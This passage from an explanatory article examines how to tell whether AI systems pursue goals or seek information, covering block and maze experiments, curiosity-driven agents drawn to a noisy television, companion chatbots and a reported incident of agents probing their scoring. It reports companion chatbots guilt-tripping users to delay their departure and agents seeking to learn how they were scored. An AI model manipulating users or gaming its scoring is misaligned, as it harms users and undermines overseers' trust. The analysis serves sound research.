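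Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In a version with two towers to build, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure each several times. It then wrote "However, for now, I'll proceed" and built towers that were not the best possible. The model had evidently described correctly what it lacked, but this was not enough to make it take more measurements.

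Long conversations can make models perform worse, but length was not the main cause of this result. The researchers tested this by leading the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, and the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

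The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025, so the individual models' scores are out of date. The models ranked fairly similarly across four tasks, which suggests the measure captures something more general than skill with blocks. The ranking also roughly matched how persistently the models rebuilt a tower that kept falling.

However, a low score does not show that a model has no goal. Everitt and colleagues measured only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt, and they note that developers may have trained models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early might be pursuing those goals at the expense of the tower, much as an employee might cut corners on a report because her manager rewards speed.

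A high score is also ambiguous. A hand-written script that measured every block 20 times, whatever the task, would score close to 1, but the goal would be the programmer's. The number of measurements can also mislead, because some of the weaker models got stuck in loops and measured the same block repeatedly. The researchers acknowledge that counting measurements does not distinguish looping from deliberate persistence.

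### Looking for a goal inside a model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a model's behaviour and probed its activations. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through square grids containing walls. The model received a text map of the whole grid, including its position and the goal, and chose one step at a time. The researchers compared each step with the shortest route.

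The model took more wrong steps in grids that were larger or had more walls, as one would expect of a system that is trying to reach the goal and finds some routes hard to work out. The researchers also rotated and reflected the grids, swapped their rows and columns, and exchanged the start and the goal. These changes should make no difference to a system trying to reach the goal, and none had a statistically significant effect on any of the measures. If the model had instead learned to drift towards, say, the bottom right corner, its performance would have changed.

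When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal steps were towards the key. In another grid, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal did not always suppress this association.

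The distraction was limited. In the grid without a door, about 97% of steps were optimal and the model reached the goal in 99% of runs, so the 75% refers to a small number of steps. In the grid with two routes, the model reached the goal slightly less often with the key present than without it (71.4% of runs against 75.5%), although slightly more of its steps were optimal. Still, the goal in the prompt cannot explain the key's effect. An assistant might similarly ask questions because they usually accompany progress, such as asking for a booking reference because conversations about bookings normally contain one.

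The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations. The better probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. It nearly always labelled the goal's square as the goal, but often gave neighbouring squares the same label. Its top prediction for the goal's position was on average less than two steps off, even in the largest grids. After the model had reasoned in writing, the map was harder to recover, but the model's next step was easier to predict (66% correct, up from 42%).

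These maps might explain some of the model's mistakes. If the internal map puts the goal one square too far to the left, a step that is wrong on the real grid might be right on the map. Arghal and colleagues found that, on average, 58% of the wrong steps were right on the internal map. They infer that many failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That inference is weaker than it sounds, because there are only four possible steps, and moving the goal or the agent slightly will often make a different one correct by chance. Overall, the model's steps agreed less often with the reconstructed maps (82.5%) than with the real grids (about 87%). Agreement with the reconstructed maps rose above the real-grid figure when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the goal and the agent, but this also gives any step more ways to count as correct.

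Recovering the goal's position from the model's activations also doesn't show that the model has a goal. The position was in the prompt, and the probe could recover the positions of some walls too. To show that the model represents the square as a place to reach, researchers would need to change that representation and see the model move toward a different square. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from grids where the goal or the agent was in another place. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced the activations at every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. They treat the causal link between the representations and the model's choices as an open problem.

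The evidence that GPT-OSS-20B pursues a goal comes from the main experiments, which required no information-seeking because the model could see the whole grid. In early trials, the researchers covered most of the grid in fog that lifted as the model moved. GPT-OSS-20B then ran into walls, retraced its steps for no reason and walked towards dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also retraced its steps and returned to dead ends. The models' written reasoning was almost entirely about the next step and hardly ever about where they had been. The researchers left this version out of the main study because they couldn't tell whether the failures came from a lack of ability or a lack of goal-directedness.

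### When information is the reward

In the block and maze tasks, information is useful only for doing something else. Researchers have also built systems that receive a reward for encountering what they could not predict, which raises the question of whether such a system wants to know things.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents this way in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games. These agents were small networks that learned from rewards, not language models. Alongside each agent, a second network tried to predict what would happen after each action. The agent's reward was the size of the prediction error:

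*r* = ‖predicted next observation − actual next observation‖²

To make prediction manageable, the researchers compared summaries of the screen instead of every pixel. As the second network learned about a place, its errors shrank and the place stopped being rewarding, so the agent had to go somewhere new to earn more reward.

Although the agents never received points from the games as a reward, those using the better kind of summary outscored an agent acting at random in 75% of the Atari games, and another agent discovered 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* The agents also learned to avoid dying. The researchers think this was because death sent an agent back to the start of the game, which it had seen so often that it could predict what would happen there. Without that explanation, the behavior might look like a wish to survive.

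They then tested the noisy-TV problem, a well-known thought experiment. An agent had to find its way through a maze of nine rooms, with a reward at the exit in addition to the reward for surprise. It never found the exit without the reward for surprise, but with that reward it usually learned to get there every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the exit reliably after long training.

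A coin toss shows why this happens. Suppose the second network must predict the result, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. Its best prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is always 0.25. A new room might produce errors of 1, then 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05 as the network learns its layout. By the third visit, the coin gives more reward than the room.

In one sense, the agent with the coin keeps getting information, since each toss resolves one bit of uncertainty about how the coin lands. But no toss helps it predict the next, so it never learns more about how anything works. Its reward measures surprise, which goes together with learning in most games, but the television surprises the agent without teaching it anything.

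Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, list four reasons why a prediction can go wrong. The network may have seen too few similar examples, the outcome may be random, the network may lack necessary information or be too simple for the problem, or its training may have failed to find a good solution. Exploration is meant to fix only the first. They therefore had the predicting network predict the output of a fixed, randomly generated network for the current observation, rather than predict the next observation. The fixed network always gives the same output for the same observation, so a large error should mean that the agent has seen few observations like this one. With no reward from the game, agents using this method found more than half the rooms in the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which points are very hard to find.

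Later tests show that the problem remained. In *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), this method failed in much the same way as the original reward when the agent received the television's pixels, because each burst of static was new to it. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared it with a method that trains an agent to reach a particular goal. The agent rewarded for novelty spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with the television as the goal-trained agent. Its success at the task fell only slightly more, by about 11% compared with 8%, so an agent can waste a lot of time on noise and still reach the goal nearly as often.

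An older idea is to reward improvement in prediction instead of error. In the coin example, the agent would receive 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15 for the room as its errors fell, and nothing for the coin. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) develops a method of this kind but describes robust exploration in the presence of noise as still an open problem. Improvement is hard to measure from a few observations, since a lucky guess after an unlucky one looks like learning. *Curiosity-Critic* found that a 1991 version of the idea did better than rewarding raw error but on average ended up worse than exploring at random. *CIG* (2026) includes tests in which the agent itself triggers the noise, as with the channel button. The agent controls when the picture changes but not what appears, and *CIG* identifies this as the setting that traps agents rewarded for prediction error.

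Even an agent stuck in front of the television may not represent surprise as a goal. Training rewarded it for surprise, but it may have learned only to press the channel button in that room. Researchers could test this by stopping the training and replacing the random channels with a single still picture. If the agent soon leaves to look for something unpredictable, its behaviour depends on surprise in some way. If it keeps pressing the button, the reward explains how the habit began, but the agent need not represent surprise at all.

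The developers had a different aim, which was to build agents that explore. They chose prediction error because it is easy to calculate and usually leads to exploration. Burda and colleagues suggest that it worked so well in games partly because designers build games so that players make progress by seeking novelty. A television in a maze gives the agent novelty without helping it make progress.

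### Questions that keep a conversation going

Companies that run assistants face a similar choice. They want to know whether a conversation was useful, but it is much easier to measure how long it lasted or whether the user came back. A system rewarded on those measures could learn to ask questions whose main effect is to get another message from the user.

AI assistants often end replies with an offer, such as "Would you like me to turn this into a table?" Some of these offers are useful, and human raters in the ProactBench study usually preferred replies that used an earlier detail to help with what came next. But an offer that would fit the end of any conversation can't depend on what this user needs. Like a shop assistant's "Anything else?", it may still be harmless, and it occasionally reminds someone of something they forgot.

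When Shaikh and colleagues added an instruction to keep the conversation going, GPT-3.5 asked more follow-up questions than human supporters did. This shows how easily a developer can get a model to ask questions that prolong a conversation. A user reading "How did that make you feel?" could not have told whether the question came from concern, from an imitation of concerned people, or from the added instruction.

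Companion apps, in which a chatbot plays a friend or partner, give stronger reasons for suspicion. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues collected 1,200 user farewells from six popular apps. In more than a third, the chatbot replied with a tactic that could delay the user's departure, such as making her feel guilty, asking why she was leaving already, or offering to show her a selfie it had just taken. In experiments with American adults, these replies increased activity after the goodbye up to 14-fold. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or annoyance, not enjoyment.

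That finding matters because people also spend longer with an assistant that is helping them. If users had stayed because they liked the chat, the companies could argue that the questions served users. The same tactics also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, so even the company may not benefit from them for long.

The study does not show what caused the replies. A company might have rewarded its model for long conversations, or written a prompt telling it to discourage goodbyes. A model could also have learned the behaviour from stories and chats in which lonely characters plead with people to stay, and reproduced it because it was playing such a character. In that case nobody would have intended the effect, though a company that saw it in its figures and did not change it would have made it part of its product. Flourish, a wellness app and one of the six studied,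 used none of these tactics, so a company can evidently build a companion without them.

Some chatbots also send the first message. In July 2025, Business Insider reported on internal documents about a Meta project to have customised chatbots message users again after a conversation. A chatbot could do this within 14 days if the user had sent it at least five messages, and it would not try again if she ignored the first attempt. The rule limits how much the chatbots pester people, but it decides who gets a follow-up by how much they have chatted before. A chatbot might accurately recall a user's job interview and send a welcome message asking how it went, but it would not follow up with a user who had sent only four messages about an urgent problem.

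In an August 2025 post about what it optimises ChatGPT for, OpenAI said it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for. It said it also looks at whether they return, because that shows the product is useful. Returning is probably a better sign of usefulness than a long session, but people also return out of habit or loneliness. The post describes the company's aim, but a model trained partly on users' ratings could still learn to end replies with questions the company never wanted.

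Researchers could run a reasonable test by observing what an assistant does when a task ends. Simulated users would finish their task and say goodbye, and half of the conversations would contain a real problem that the user had not mentioned, such as the early last train. An assistant serving the user would mention the problem if there was one and otherwise let the user leave. An assistant that asked something in every conversation would be serving someone's interest in continuing it, or repeating a habit. User satisfaction would not be enough to judge the result, as the experiment on clarifying questions showed.

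### Wanting to know how one is scored

In August 2026, the research nonprofit METR judged that OpenAI agents involved in a July security incident seemed mainly to want to understand how they were being scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). If so, they were seeking information that neither their users nor their developers had wanted them to look for.

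The evidence for a motive like this comes largely from what agents write while they work. Such text is useful but a weak basis for attributing a motive, since the models that chose laboratory experiments wrote about exploring and then did little of it. The investigators also had an AI system read much of the material. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, described its analysis as "very credulous" because the agents' reasoning often swayed it. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators noticed no lies from their AI system but were not confident they would have detected any.

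An agent could have several motives for studying its scoring. It might want a high score and need to know how to get one. It might be trying to do what its developers want and treat the scoring rule as the best available statement of what that is. It might have a habit of inspecting whatever checks its work, because doing so often helped in training. Or it might find the scoring interesting for its own sake, as the agents in the maze were drawn to the television because of what their reward measured.

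Controlled tests on harmless tasks could tell some of these apart. If researchers put the complete scoring rule in the prompt, an agent that wants to know the rule should stop looking for it, while a habit of inspecting might continue. If they convince the agent that nobody will use the score, an agent that cares only about scoring well loses its reason to investigate. They could also write a rule that rewards something the user plainly doesn't want, such as a longer report than she asked for. An agent that learns this rule and then pads the report is pursuing the score, while one that still writes the short report was using the rule, at most, as a clue to what the user wanted.

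Random scores would be a version of the noisy television. Once an agent had found that its score didn't depend on its work, it would gain nothing by studying the scores further, unless it sought surprise for its own sake.

Training records could provide evidence that behaviour alone cannot. The Decoder reports that METR wants a full investigation to cover, among other things, whether the behaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the agents would have gone further under other circumstances. Researchers with access to saved versions of a model could run the same tests on versions from before and after a suspect run. If only the later versions looked for the scoring rule, and a copy did not look for one after training on the same tasks with no scoring rule to discover, the reward would explain where the behaviour came from. The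 researchers would still need the tests with changed rules and unused scores to tell whether the later versions had learned a goal or a habit.
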